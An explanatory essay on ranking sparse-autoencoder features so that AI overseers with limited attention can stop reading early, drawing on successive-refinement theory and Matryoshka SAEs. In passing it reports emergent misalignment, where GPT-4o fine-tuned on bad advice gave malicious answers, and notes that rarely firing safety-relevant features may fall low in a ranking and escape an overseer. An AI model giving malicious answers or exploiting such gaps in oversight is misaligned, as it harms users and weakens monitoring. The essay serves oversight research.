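# Coarse-to-fine explanations of model internals for overseers with limited attention

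## What a ranked explanation of a model's internals is

A ranked explanation of an AI model's internals is a list of the concepts that appear to be active inside the model, sorted from most to least important. It is written for an overseer, a person or system that reads explanations of a model to judge whether the model is safe. Interpretability tools produce far more material than any overseer could read, so someone has to choose the order, and the overseer has to stop partway through. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with the length of messages, has a well-studied version of this problem. Engineers wanted to send a picture over a slow line so that a receiver who disconnected early would still have a usable picture.

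The explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design a network's training but do not write the procedures it ends up using, and almost never understand them. Their review divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Ranking can begin only after the first step.

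### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Its activation after layer 12 has 2,304 numbers, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). Earlier layers pass their results to later ones only through activations, so activations are a natural place to look when explaining a model's internals.

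Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little about what they represent. Sharkey and colleagues recount how researchers found single neurons responding to several kinds of thing. A common working hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern across all the numbers in the list, and that each activation is the sum of a few such patterns.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those patterns. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a list of strengths f = s(Ax + a), where the table A and the list a hold learned numbers and the function s sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

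x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, each f is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. A direction and its strength together make up a feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has numbers, but only a few directions are active on any one token.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately while using few features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) does this by minimising the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty for every feature with a strength above zero. Other designs keep only the K largest strengths. This sparsity is for the reader's benefit, since an account of an activation that used thousands of features would be no easier to follow than the raw numbers.

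A trained feature has no name, so researchers look at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and write a label such as "punctuation marks", or have another language model write one.

### The size of the reading problem

A single SAE can have more features than an overseer has time to read. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In one of them, about 40 features are active on each token, so a 500-token page produces about 20,000 feature activations at that layer alone. Reading the labels of all its features, at one minute each, would take almost 1,100 hours. Even then, the explanation would be incomplete, because the SAE's reconstructions account for only 70% of the variance in the layer's activations.

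Other dictionaries are larger. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total, though Lieberum and colleagues expect many of these to overlap. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes single dictionaries of up to a million features for the newer Gemma 3 models.

### Putting features in order

Ranking features means giving each one a score and sorting by it. For a single token, an overseer could sort the 40 active features by strength. Judging the model as a whole requires scores based on many texts, and safety researchers already use lists ranked this way.

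Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained the company's GPT-4o further on bad advice in one narrow field, after which it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find what had changed inside the model, they ran the versions from before and after this training on 44 test prompts and ranked the 2.1 million features in their dictionary by how much each one's average strength had risen. They took 1,000 features from the upper end of the list and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes. Ten features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. They did not test the features below the cut, which made up more than 99.9% of the dictionary.

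Such a cut looks reasonable when a few features account for most of the total score. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found this pattern in a similar experiment on several models. Between 7% and 27% of features shifted at all, and a small fraction of them made up most of the shift. The researchers then classified by hand only the features at the extremes of the list, taking the top 200. This pattern shows that the top-ranked features account for most of the change in activation, but not whether they also account for most of the change in behaviour.

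The order also depends on the score used to rank the features. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a later paper by two of the OpenAI researchers, compares two rankings of features from the same kind of dictionary. One sorts features by how much their activation differs between a misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The other sorts them by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature pushed the model towards the bad answer. The researchers examined the top 100 features in each list. The attribution list contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the misbehaviour, so two overseers who each read 100 features would have learned different things from the two lists.

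### An explanation as a message

Comparing two orders requires a measure of how good a partial explanation is. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) provides one by treating an SAE as a means of communication. A sender describes an activation, to within some tolerance, by transmitting only the active features and their strengths. The receiver has a copy of the decoder and uses it to add them up.

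The length of this message is at most about

(number of active features) × (bits per strength + log₂ of the dictionary size).

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the feature. For an SAE on the older model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each feature's strength, Ayonrinde and colleagues get 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending the activation directly. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance. The same formula gives 7 + 16 = 23 bits for each feature in the Gemma dictionary above, so 40 features take 920 bits, and a reader who stops after ten has received 230.

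Any explanation has a rate, which is its length, and a distortion, which is the average error that remains after someone has read it. The budget is the highest rate that a given overseer has the attention to read. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) measures rate in active features instead of bits, and distortion as mean squared reconstruction error. Which unit best matches a reader's attention is a separate question.

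Because the decoder only adds features together, a reader who stops partway through the message still has a partial reconstruction of the activation. Suppose an activation is the sum of three features at right angles to one another, with lengths 3, 2 and 1. The squared error is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 before the reader has seen any features, 5 after the longest, and 1 after the two longest. Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition that matters for human readers, called independent additivity, which requires that each feature can be understood without knowing the others. If the fifth feature on a list changed the meaning of the first four, someone who stopped at four would be misled.

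How low can the distortion go at a given rate? The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest rate at which any description, however clever, can bring the average distortion down to D. In the textbook treatment by Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, it equals the minimum of the mutual information I(X; X̂), a measure of how much the description X̂ reveals about the source X, over all ways of producing descriptions whose average distortion is at most D. For numbers drawn independently from a bell curve (a Gaussian source), with squared error as the distortion, the answer is a short formula:

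R(D) = ½ log₂(variance / D), for D no larger than the variance.

If the variance is 1 and the tolerable error is ¼, the rate is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per number. Each further bit divides the error by four. The first bit removes 0.75 of the original error, the second about 0.19 and the third about 0.05, so the early part of a good description removes most of the error. When the tolerable error exceeds the variance, the rate is zero because the receiver can guess the average every time and needs no message (Weissman, Chen and Kriss, 2018, *Lecture 12*).

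Using the one bit to report whether a single number is positive or negative leaves an error of 0.36. Cover and Thomas show that reaching the limit of 0.25 requires describing long blocks of numbers together. Activations also need not follow a bell curve, and an SAE can send only messages of one particular form. R(D) is best read as a lower bound on the error of any explanation of a given length, and an SAE may not come near it.

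### Three ways to serve readers with different budgets

Suppose several overseers want to inspect the same model, one with time for ten features and another with time for a thousand. The most direct solution is to write a separate explanation for each budget. SAE researchers do roughly this now. Bussmann and colleagues say the recommended practice is to train dictionaries of several sizes and evaluate each one, which takes a lot of compute. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope offers seven sizes, from about 16,000 features to about a million, each at several levels of sparsity. Each dictionary can be as good as possible for its size, but a reader who finishes a small one and wants more has to start again with another, whose features may not match the ones they have already learned.

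The alternative is one ordered explanation that a reader can stop reading at any point. Each shorter version is a prefix of every longer one. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) describes an image compression scheme that works this way. All users receive a coarse picture, and those with fast connections then receive the detail from the same stream. Bussmann and colleagues have built the idea into SAE training by making the early part of the dictionary reconstruct activations without the rest.

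The explanation can also take the form of answers to the overseer's questions instead of a fixed text. For example, the overseer might ask whether the model is treating the conversation as a test, then use their limited attention to read the answer and pursue any follow-up questions.

Ranking the features means nobody has to know in advance where reading will stop. An overseer may plan to skim and then find something alarming in the third item, or may plan a full audit and be called away to another model. An explanation written for exactly 100 features suits neither. With a single order, an overseer who reads 1,000 features has also seen everything that an overseer who reads ten has seen, so the two can compare notes. *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) states the corresponding aim for data compression as a description that is optimal wherever it is interrupted.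 It also shows why this is hard. For a single number from a bell curve, the best two-bit description extends the best one-bit description, but the best three-bit description does not extend the best two-bit one, so the sender has to know from the start that three bits are available to use them well.

### Two questions and four views

One ranking of features may not be optimal at every budget, because the best single feature may not belong to the best pair. In an invented example, an activation is the exact sum of two features, "red" and "triangle", which have equal length and are at right angles. The dictionary also contains a composite feature, "red triangle", whose direction is two parts red, two parts triangle and one part something irrelevant, so it points almost along their sum. An overseer with time for one feature should read the composite, which leaves 11% of the squared error, whereas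 "red" or "triangle" alone would leave 50%. An overseer with time for two should read "red" and "triangle", which leave no error. Starting with the composite and then adding "red" would leave 10%. Equitz and Cover proved exactly when a data compression problem avoids this conflict, but applying their result to a model's internals is mostly inference.

A ranking could minimize distortion at every budget and still serve an overseer badly, because distortion is an average. Omitting a feature that fires on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, however much that token matters for safety. A ranking by error reduction will therefore tend to place the feature far down the list, where a reader who stops early will miss it.

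There are four possible views on whether explanations of model internals can be put in a useful order. One is that a single ordered explanation can work for any amount of attention, with a small loss of accuracy. Another is that short and long explanations need different features, so no single list can be good at both lengths. A third is that explanations can be ordered, but there is no one right order because importance depends on what the overseer wants to know. The most radical view is that overseers should abandon the list and use their limited attention to ask questions.

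## When the best short description is the beginning of the best long one

In Equitz and Cover's example of a single number drawn from a bell curve, the best short description stops being the beginning of the best longer one at the third bit. Take a curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One bit, which reports the number's sign, leaves an average squared error of 0.3634. With two bits, the sender reports which of four intervals contains the number, and the error is smallest when the intervals meet at 0 and ±0.98. The boundary at 0 hasn't moved, so the second bit only has to divide each half in two.

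Three bits give eight intervals, whose best boundaries are 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. A sender who has already transmitted the best two-bit description can divide its four intervals further but cannot move the boundary at 0.98 out to 1.05. Keeping the boundary at 0.98 adds less than 4% to the error, so one sequence of bits can serve all three lengths with little loss of accuracy.

### Describing many numbers at once

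The boundaries conflict because the first bit changes the shape of what remains to be described. Once the receiver knows the sign, the remaining uncertainty is half a bell curve, with a sharp edge at zero and a tail on the other side. Dividing this lopsided shape with the next bit is a different problem from dividing the original curve.

When the sender describes numbers in long blocks, each step leaves errors that are distributed like the original numbers but smaller. Suppose the sender describes n numbers together at one bit per number. Sender and receiver share a list of 2ⁿ candidate blocks, and the sender transmits the list position of the candidate closest to the real block. With a large n and a good list, the average squared error approaches the limit of 0.25, and the errors look like fresh draws from a bell curve with variance 0.25. Describing these errors is the original problem at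 half the scale, so another bit per number divides the average squared error by four again, and the sender never has to revise the earlier description.

*Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (No, Ingber and Weissman, 2015) approximates how many bits beyond the theoretical limit a block of a given length needs when its numbers follow a bell curve. If the sender wants to miss the error target at most 1% of the time, a block of 100 numbers needs about 0.24 extra bits per number, and a block of 2,304 numbers (the size of a Gemma-2-2B activation) needs about 0.05. The paper also proves that a nested description can match this performance at both stages, so for this source nesting requires no additional bits at that level of precision either.

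### The Markov condition

Only some other sources share this property of bell curves, and the general theorem identifies which ones. Let D₁ be the error that a reader of the short description will accept, and D₂ the smaller error that a reader of the long one wants. For such a source X, the sender first transmits R(D₁) bits per number, and the receiver uses them to build a coarse reconstruction X̂₁. The sender then adds R(D₂) − R(D₁) bits per number, and the receiver builds a fine reconstruction X̂₂. The total is R(D₂), the same rate the long description would need alone, so the excess rate is zero.

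Equitz and Cover proved that this is possible exactly when some optimal coarse reconstruction and some optimal fine one form a Markov chain with the source:

X → X̂₂ → X̂₁, or in full p(x̂₁, x̂₂ | x) = p(x̂₂ | x) p(x̂₁ | x̂₂).

The chain means that someone with the fine reconstruction could blur it to produce the coarse one, without looking at the source again. The fine reconstruction therefore already contains any information about the source that the coarse one does.

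The proof that the chain is necessary takes two lines in the version by Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues, in *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria*. It uses conditional mutual information, I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂), which is how much X̂₁ reveals about X to someone who already has X̂₂. Suppose a nested description does reach the limit at both stages. Then

R(D₁) ≥ I(X; X̂₁) ≥ R(D₁)

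R(D₂) ≥ I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) = I(X; X̂₂) + I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂) ≥ I(X; X̂₂) ≥ R(D₂).

The left inequality on each line holds because a message cannot convey more bits of information than it contains. The right inequality holds because R(D) is by definition the least information any reconstruction with error D can carry. Each line begins and ends with the same quantity, so every inequality must be an equality. The coarse and fine reconstructions are therefore both optimal, and I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂) is zero, which is the Markov condition.

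Proving the converse requires constructing a working code from the chain, and this code has the structure of a tree. The sender and receiver generate 2^(nR(D₁)) coarse candidates at random from the distribution of X̂₁. Under each coarse candidate, they generate 2^(n(R(D₂) − R(D₁))) fine candidates from the distribution of X̂₂ given X̂₁. To describe a block, the sender finds the closest coarse candidate, transmits its position, and then searches only the fine candidates under it.

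The open question is whether one branch holds enough candidates. A random fine candidate on the chosen branch fits the block with a probability of about 2^(−n I(X; X̂₂ | X̂₁)), so the branch needs roughly 2^(n I(X; X̂₂ | X̂₁)) of them. The chain rule for information gives

I(X; X̂₂ | X̂₁) = I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) − I(X; X̂₁) = I(X; X̂₂) − I(X; X̂₁) = R(D₂) − R(D₁).

The middle step uses the Markov condition to reduce I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) to I(X; X̂₂). The branch is just large enough. Without the condition, the sender would need a larger branch and so a longer addendum.

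Tuncel and Rose (2003), in *Additive Successive Refinement*, credit Koshelev with showing that the condition is sufficient, and Equitz and Cover with later showing that it is also necessary. *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) states the theorem in a form that still holds if the two stages measure error differently, which matters for an overseer whose question changes partway through.

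### Sources that refine without loss

For bell-curve numbers with variance σ² and squared error, the chain can be written down directly. It is easiest to build it backwards, starting from the coarse reconstruction and adding independent bell-curve pieces until the source appears:

- X̂₁ has variance σ² − D₁.
- X̂₂ = X̂₁ + U, where U has variance D₁ − D₂.
- X = X̂₂ + Z, where Z has variance D₂.

Building the source out of its own description looks odd, but the theorem asks only for a joint distribution with the right properties. The three variances add up to σ², so X has the distribution it should have. The error of the fine reconstruction is Z, with variance D₂. The error of the coarse one is U + Z, with variance D₁. Since Z is independent of everything before it, someone who has X̂₂ learns nothing more about X from X̂₁, and the Markov condition holds. The rates add up as well:

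½ log₂(σ²/D₁) + ½ log₂(D₁/D₂) = ½ log₂(σ²/D₂).

With a variance of 1 and error targets of 0.25 and 0.0625, the coarse reconstruction has variance 0.75, the refinement adds 0.1875, and 0.0625 remains as error. Each stage uses one bit per number.

The tree also lets the sender search with far fewer comparisons. For a block of 20 numbers at two bits each, finding the best description in one step would mean comparing the block with 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. With the tree, the sender makes 2²⁰ comparisons at each of two stages, about two million in all.

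Equitz and Cover prove refinability for two more cases. One is any source with a finite set of symbols under Hamming distortion, which is the share of symbols that the receiver gets wrong. The symbol probabilities in the best reconstruction come from subtracting a fixed amount from every source symbol's probability, discarding the symbols that fall to zero or below, and rescaling the rest. A looser error target means subtracting more, so a coarse reconstruction may not use the rarest symbols. Tightening the target can add symbols to the reconstruction but never removes any.

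The other case is a Laplacian source with absolute error as the distortion. A Laplacian distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. When the long description halves the error, it leaves a quarter of the coarse values unchanged and shifts the rest by amounts drawn from a Laplacian distribution.

### A source that does not

Refinement can fail even for a source with only three symbols. Let the symbols be 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities (1 − p)/2, p and (1 − p)/2, and let the error be the distance between the true symbol and the guess. Equitz and Cover show that refinement can fail whenever p is below 3 − 2√2, about 0.17.

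When p = 0.1, a receiver with no message guesses 2 every time and has an average error of 0.9. If the target error is only slightly lower, at 0.84, the best description still reconstructs half of the symbols as 2, as a hedge. If the target is 0.40, the best description reconstructs every symbol as 1 or 3 and is right about 75% of the time. It misses every 2, but this adds little to the average error because 2s are rare.

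The fine reconstruction therefore contains no information about whether the true symbol is a 2. The chance is 10% whether X̂₂ is 1 or 3. If the Markov condition held, X̂₁ would depend on X only through X̂₂, so the chance would also be 10% for every value of X̂₁. But the true symbol is a 2 in 11.1% of cases where the coarse reconstruction is 2, and in 8.9% of the others. The coarse description holds a little information that the best fine description omits, so I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂) is above zero and the proof fails at its second line.

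That information matters very little. The coarse description takes 0.017 bits per symbol and the fine one 0.31, so a sender who sent both in full instead of nesting them would use only 0.017 more bits per symbol than the fine description alone. The example proves that refinement can fail, without showing that failure requires many extra bits.

For the same source, when p is above 0.17, both descriptions use all three symbols, and Equitz and Cover give an exact test based on the slope of R(D) at the two error levels. With p = 0.2, a description with an error of 0.68 refines without loss to one with an error of 0.22, but not to one with an error of 0.53, so a large step can succeed when a smaller one from the same starting point fails. If this carried over to explanations of a model, evidence that a ranking works well at 10 features and at 1,000 would not show how well it works at 100.

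Refinement can also fail under squared error. Chow and Berger (1997), in *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures*, proved that it fails for a source made of two equal bell curves side by side. Values along a direction inside a model would also have two humps if they clustered around one value when a concept was present and another when it was absent. They would match Chow and Berger's source only if the concept were present half the time and the spread around both values were the same. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that activations refine just because a single bell curve does.

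### What nesting costs when refinement fails

An overseer might happily accept an ordered explanation that is slightly too long. The exact price is known in principle from Rimoldi (1994), in *Successive refinement of information: characterization of the achievable rates*, which covers every source, refinable or not. In the notation of No and colleagues, a sender can reach errors D₁ and D₂ with R₁ bits per number in the short description and R₂ in total exactly when some pair of reconstructions meets the error targets and satisfies

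I(X; X̂₁) ≤ R₁ and I(X; X̂₁, X̂₂) ≤ R₂.

The total must cover both reconstructions, so it exceeds I(X; X̂₂) by I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂), the information that the short description contains and the long one would have left out. The sender can choose which description to make worse. A slightly worse short description may serve as the beginning of a better long one, and the reverse is also possible.

Computing this region for a real source is hard, so general limits on the loss are useful. Lastras and Berger (2001), in *All sources are nearly successively refinable*, studied sources whose numbers are independent draws from one distribution. They showed that under squared error the excess rate never has to exceed half a bit per number at either stage, whatever the distribution and the two targets. Similar limits hold for more than two stages. Feng and Effros (2003), in *Improved bounds for the rate loss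 of multiresolution source codes*, later tightened these limits.

| How the sender places the loss | Lastras and Berger | Feng and Effros |
|---|---|---|
| Shared between the two descriptions | at most 0.5 bits in each | below 0.3802 bits in each |
| Short description optimal, long one pays | at most 1 bit | below 0.7250 bits |
| Long description optimal, short one pays | at most 0.5 bits, if the long one is accurate enough | below 1.1610 bits at any accuracy |

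For data stored at eight bits per number, half a bit adds about 6%, so "nearly" is fair. SAE explanations are far shorter. Naming the 40 active features from a dictionary of 65,536 takes about 481 bits if order doesn't matter. Half a bit on each of an activation's 2,304 numbers allows an excess of 1,152 bits, more than twice that length. Feng and Effros's tighter figure lowers the allowed excess to 876 bits, which is still far more than 481.

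The sender can do better by simply writing the best ten-feature explanation, then a separate forty-feature explanation, and accepting the repetition. At 23 bits per feature, including strengths, the shorter explanation adds 230 bits to the longer one's 920, or 25%. The universal bounds are useful when a description uses several bits per number, but the forty-feature explanation uses only 0.4, and at that rate the bounds guarantee no better result than repetition does.

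The theorems also assume independent numbers, but a model's activations are correlated, and a bit of transmission may be a poor unit for a reader's attention. So the half-bit result is weak support for the idea that explanations are nearly refinable. They may still be, since the actual loss may be far below the limit.

### When the pieces have to add up

The theorem allows more flexible refinement than an SAE can perform. The receiver can interpret the second message in any way that depends on the first, while an SAE's decoder can only add each feature's fixed direction, regardless of what came before it.

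Tuncel and Rose studied additive refinement, in which the receiver adds to the coarse reconstruction a vector determined by the new message alone. Engineers prefer such codes because they need less memory. With 1,000 possible coarse messages and 1,000 possible refinements, an unrestricted receiver may have to store a million fine reconstructions, while an additive one stores 2,000 vectors.

For a source that can be refined without loss, additive refinement reaches the same limit if the coarse reconstruction and the added vector are statistically independent. Gaussian sources meet this condition because U is independent of X̂₁ in the construction above. Laplacian sources under absolute error also meet it.

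For a source that takes only two values, the best refinement does not add the same set of corrections to every coarse reconstruction. Suppose the source is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the receiver may guess any number, and the distortion is squared error. The best coarse description might reconstruct the source as 0.3 or 0.7, and the best fine one as 0.1 or 0.9. The refinement must then add 0.6 or subtract 0.2 if the receiver starts from 0.3, and add 0.2 or subtract 0.6 if it starts from 0.7, so no single list of two corrections works for both. Tuncel and Rose prove that a two-valued source is refinable at every level of error but that its optimal refinement is never additive.

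Even if activations are proven refinable, a ranked list of features would therefore also have to pass the stricter additive test to be optimal at every length. This is an inference from Tuncel and Rose's result, which concerns codes for signals such as speech. It is consistent with the requirement of independent additivity that Ayonrinde and colleagues set for human readers.

All of these results also assume that the sender knows from the start that some readers will stop early, whereas ranking the features of a finished SAE orders a description that nobody designed to be cut. In *Stealing Bits From a Quantized Source*, Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2006) analysed the equivalent problem in compression, where someone has to shorten a description without having planned for it. They found the best trade-off between length and error that can be guaranteed without planning, which generally differs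 from the best one with planning.

### Errors that matter more in some directions

Plain squared error weights every number in an activation equally. A model's later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others, so an overseer would want errors in the influential directions to count for more. A recent proof shows that with this kind of weighting, the best short description can still be the beginning of the best long one.

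In *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026) wanted a single compressed copy of a language model that a device could load at several levels of precision. Let W be the table of weights in one layer and X a fixed table of typical inputs to it. They measure distortion as the expected squared size of the error in the layer's output, (W − Ŵ)X, where Ŵ is the compressed version of W. They prove that if the entries of W are drawn independently from the same bell curve with mean zero, W is successively refinable under this measure.

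X mixes the entries of W, so an error in one can offset an error in another. The proof removes this mixing in two steps. It first substitutes Y = WX, which turns the weighted error on W into ordinary squared error on Y. The entries of Y are still correlated, so it then rotates them into independent Gaussian components with different variances.

The best way to divide bits among such components is reverse water-filling. This rule sets a level μ and gives each component whose variance is above μ enough bits to bring its error down to μ. Components with variance below μ get none. If the variances are 4, 1 and ¼, setting μ = 1 gives one bit to the largest component and none to the others. Lowering μ to ¼ keeps that bit and adds two more, one for the largest component and one for the middle one. Lowering μ never removes bits from a component, and each component can be refined without loss because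 it is a bell curve, so the whole description can be too.

In the example, optimizing for the average also leaves the smallest component undescribed at both levels. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026) concludes that optimal early stages can contain no information about a question that depends on a low-variance component.

Babaoglu and colleagues proved their theorem for weights. The same substitution would work for bell-curve activations with a fixed weighting of errors, so refinability under squared error depends on the bell curve but not on treating all directions alike. They report that real weights are only roughly bell-shaped, with heavier tails, and they rotate the weights before compression to bring them closer to a bell curve. The method they build on describes weights as sums of vectors from several lists, which have no natural order. They therefore had to train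 the lists so that the first few give a good approximation without the rest. The resulting models predicted text better than those from earlier methods that also offer several precisions in one copy.

Fixing the weights in advance matters. Nayak and colleagues showed that refinement of two correlated, normally distributed numbers can fail when the reader sets a separate error limit for each number instead of one limit on a weighted total. When both limits are loose, the shortest description sends a single combination of the two numbers, and the receiver estimates both from it. Each limit fixes the share of that number's variance that the description has to explain, and the ratio between the two shares determines the best combination to send. If the reader later tightens the limits in a way that changes this ratio, the sender has already transmitted the wrong combination. As long as the limits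 stay loose, refinement without loss therefore requires the ratio to stay the same. When both the original and the later limits are tight, refinement always succeeds. The largest loss they found was 0.161 bits, excluding degenerate cases where a limit could be tightened without sending more bits.

### Descriptions written to answer one question

An overseer may not want to reconstruct the activation at all. They may have one question and want only the information that bears on it. The information bottleneck is the standard formulation of this problem. Let X be the source, Y the answer to the question and T the description. The sender chooses T to

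maximise I(Y; T), subject to I(X; T) ≤ λ,

where λ is the number of bits the description may carry about the source. The measure of quality is now information about the answer, and errors that have no bearing on Y cost nothing.

In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) asked when, for a fixed question, the best description at a small λ can be the beginning of the best one at a larger λ. They compare the problem to teaching. A beginner's account may be the best one for someone who will go no further, yet contain things that an advanced student has to unlearn.

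As in Equitz and Cover's theorem, the source, the long description and the short description must form a Markov chain. Charvin and colleagues prove that the chain exists in three cases: when the source and the answer each have only two possible values, when they are jointly Gaussian (together they follow a multi-dimensional bell curve), and when the question is deterministic, meaning that the source fully determines the answer.

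The deterministic case looks the most promising for oversight, because a model's activations determine the answers to many questions about it. But the optimal description used in the proof has little practical use. It gives the correct answer with some probability and a blank otherwise, and a larger budget only makes blanks less frequent. Charvin and colleagues call this solution not very interesting and leave open whether better ones exist.

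For other sources they offer a geometric test. After receiving a message, a reader assigns a probability to each possible state of the source, and this set of probabilities can be plotted as a point. If refinement holds, every point that the short description can produce lies inside the shape whose corners are the points from the long description. Under a mild technical condition, the reverse is also true. The three-symbol source above fails the test because its long description produces two points on a line where the chance of a 2 is always 10%, and the short description's points lie off that line.

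Charvin and colleagues applied the test to small, randomly generated problems and found that exact refinement often fails, but only slightly. They measured how much information about the source the short description must contain that the long one lacks, as a share of the total in the two descriptions together. In the six examples they report in detail, this share was between 0.31% and 2.03% at the worst combination of budgets. It never exceeded 5.4% in anything they tried, and it did not grow as the problems became larger.

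The largest problem had 20 possible source values and 10 possible answers, far fewer than a language model would involve, and the authors warn that the pattern may not carry over. They also know of no link between their measure and excess rate, so a loss of 2% does not mean that a nested description is 2% longer. Within those limits, their results are the most direct evidence that a fixed question can be answered in nearly optimal stages even when the exact theorem does not apply.

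The loss was also uneven, often dropping sharply when the long description's budget became large enough for the best description to use one more distinct message. The extra message widens the shape in the geometric test, so the shape can enclose points it missed before. If larger problems behave this way, some stopping points in an ordered explanation would be much better than others, and an author could place the breaks at the better ones.

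Charvin and colleagues also use a classical theorem of Sherman, Stein and Blackwell to show how refinement affects decisions. If the best long description refines the best short one, its reader can do at least as well on every decision about the source, including decisions unrelated to the question the description was written for. Otherwise, the reader of the short description would do better on at least one decision. So if two overseers receive separately optimised explanations, the one with the longer explanation could do worse on at least one decision.

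## The case that one ordered explanation can serve every budget

The first view relies more on training than on theorems. The half-bit bound is too loose to show that a short explanation loses little by being the start of a longer one. But if developers train a dictionary so that every prefix must reconstruct activations on its own, they have planned for early stopping from the start, as the theorems require of a sender. One ordered dictionary might then replace the seven sizes that Gemma Scope offers for a single layer. The strongest version of this view is that a reader who stops at any point has nearly the best explanation of that length. Bussmann and colleagues argue more modestly that one SAE with both general and specific features would save researchers from training several.

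### Where nesting costs nothing

Principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises data with a few directions, is the ideal case of one ordering that serves every budget. It takes the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The squared error after k directions is the sum of the variances along the remaining ones. If the variances are 4, 1 and ¼, the error falls from 5.25 to 1.25, then to 0.25, then to zero. A theorem by Eckart and Young shows that no other k directions leave a smaller error. The best two directions include the best one, and the best three include the best two, so a reader who stops at any point has a summary as accurate as one built for that length.

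Ordinary training does not produce this order. A linear autoencoder, which is an SAE without the sparsity, can describe data with variances 4 and 1 perfectly using either the two principal directions or the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. But someone who reads only the first direction is left with an error of 1 with the principal directions and 2.5 with the rotated ones.

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, removed this ambiguity with a small change to training. At each step, the computer draws a random number b, deletes every unit after the b-th and adjusts the rest to reduce the error. Over many steps this minimises

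p(1)E₁ + p(2)E₂ + … + p(K)E_K,

where E_b is the average squared error with only the first b units, and p(b) is the chance of drawing b.

PCA minimises every E_b at once, so it minimises this sum whatever the weights. If every p(b) is above zero, any other solution that minimises the sum must also minimise every E_b, including E_K, the error at full length. Ordering therefore does not increase the error even for someone who reads everything. Rippel and colleagues prove that if the decoder's directions must also have unit length and be at right angles to each other, the only solution is the principal directions in order of variance.

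If the weight p(b) is the share of a broadcaster's audience that receives exactly b bits, training with these weights minimises the average error over the whole audience. For an overseer, p(b) would be the chance that they stop reading after b features.

Two later results limit what this training achieves in practice. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that training on only a few lengths, such as 2, 4 and 8, puts the blocks between those lengths in the right order, but the directions inside each block can still rotate freely. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) finds that training approaches the right order very slowly. The difficulty depends on the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss near its minimum.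 For k directions, that ratio is at least 8(k − 1)² even with the best possible weights, which is 648 for ten directions and 78,408 for a hundred. In Bao and colleagues' tests on artificial data with many directions, training failed to reach the ordered solution even though the reconstruction error fell quickly, so a low error is no evidence that the order is right. They also found a modified training rule that recovers the order much faster, but only for linear autoencoders.

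### Matryoshka sparse autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs and named the result after Russian nesting dolls. Their main dictionary has 65,536 features and five nested parts, and its loss is

‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₄₃₃₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₇₂₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖² + αL_aux.

Each x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m features. The fifth term is the error an ordinary SAE would minimise, and the four before it penalise poor reconstruction when the dictionary is cut short. L_aux is a standard term that revives features that have stopped firing. The loss has no sparsity penalty because the SAE keeps only the strongest activations, at an average of, say, 40 per token. It selects them once from the whole dictionary, and each shorter reconstruction uses those that fall among its first m features.

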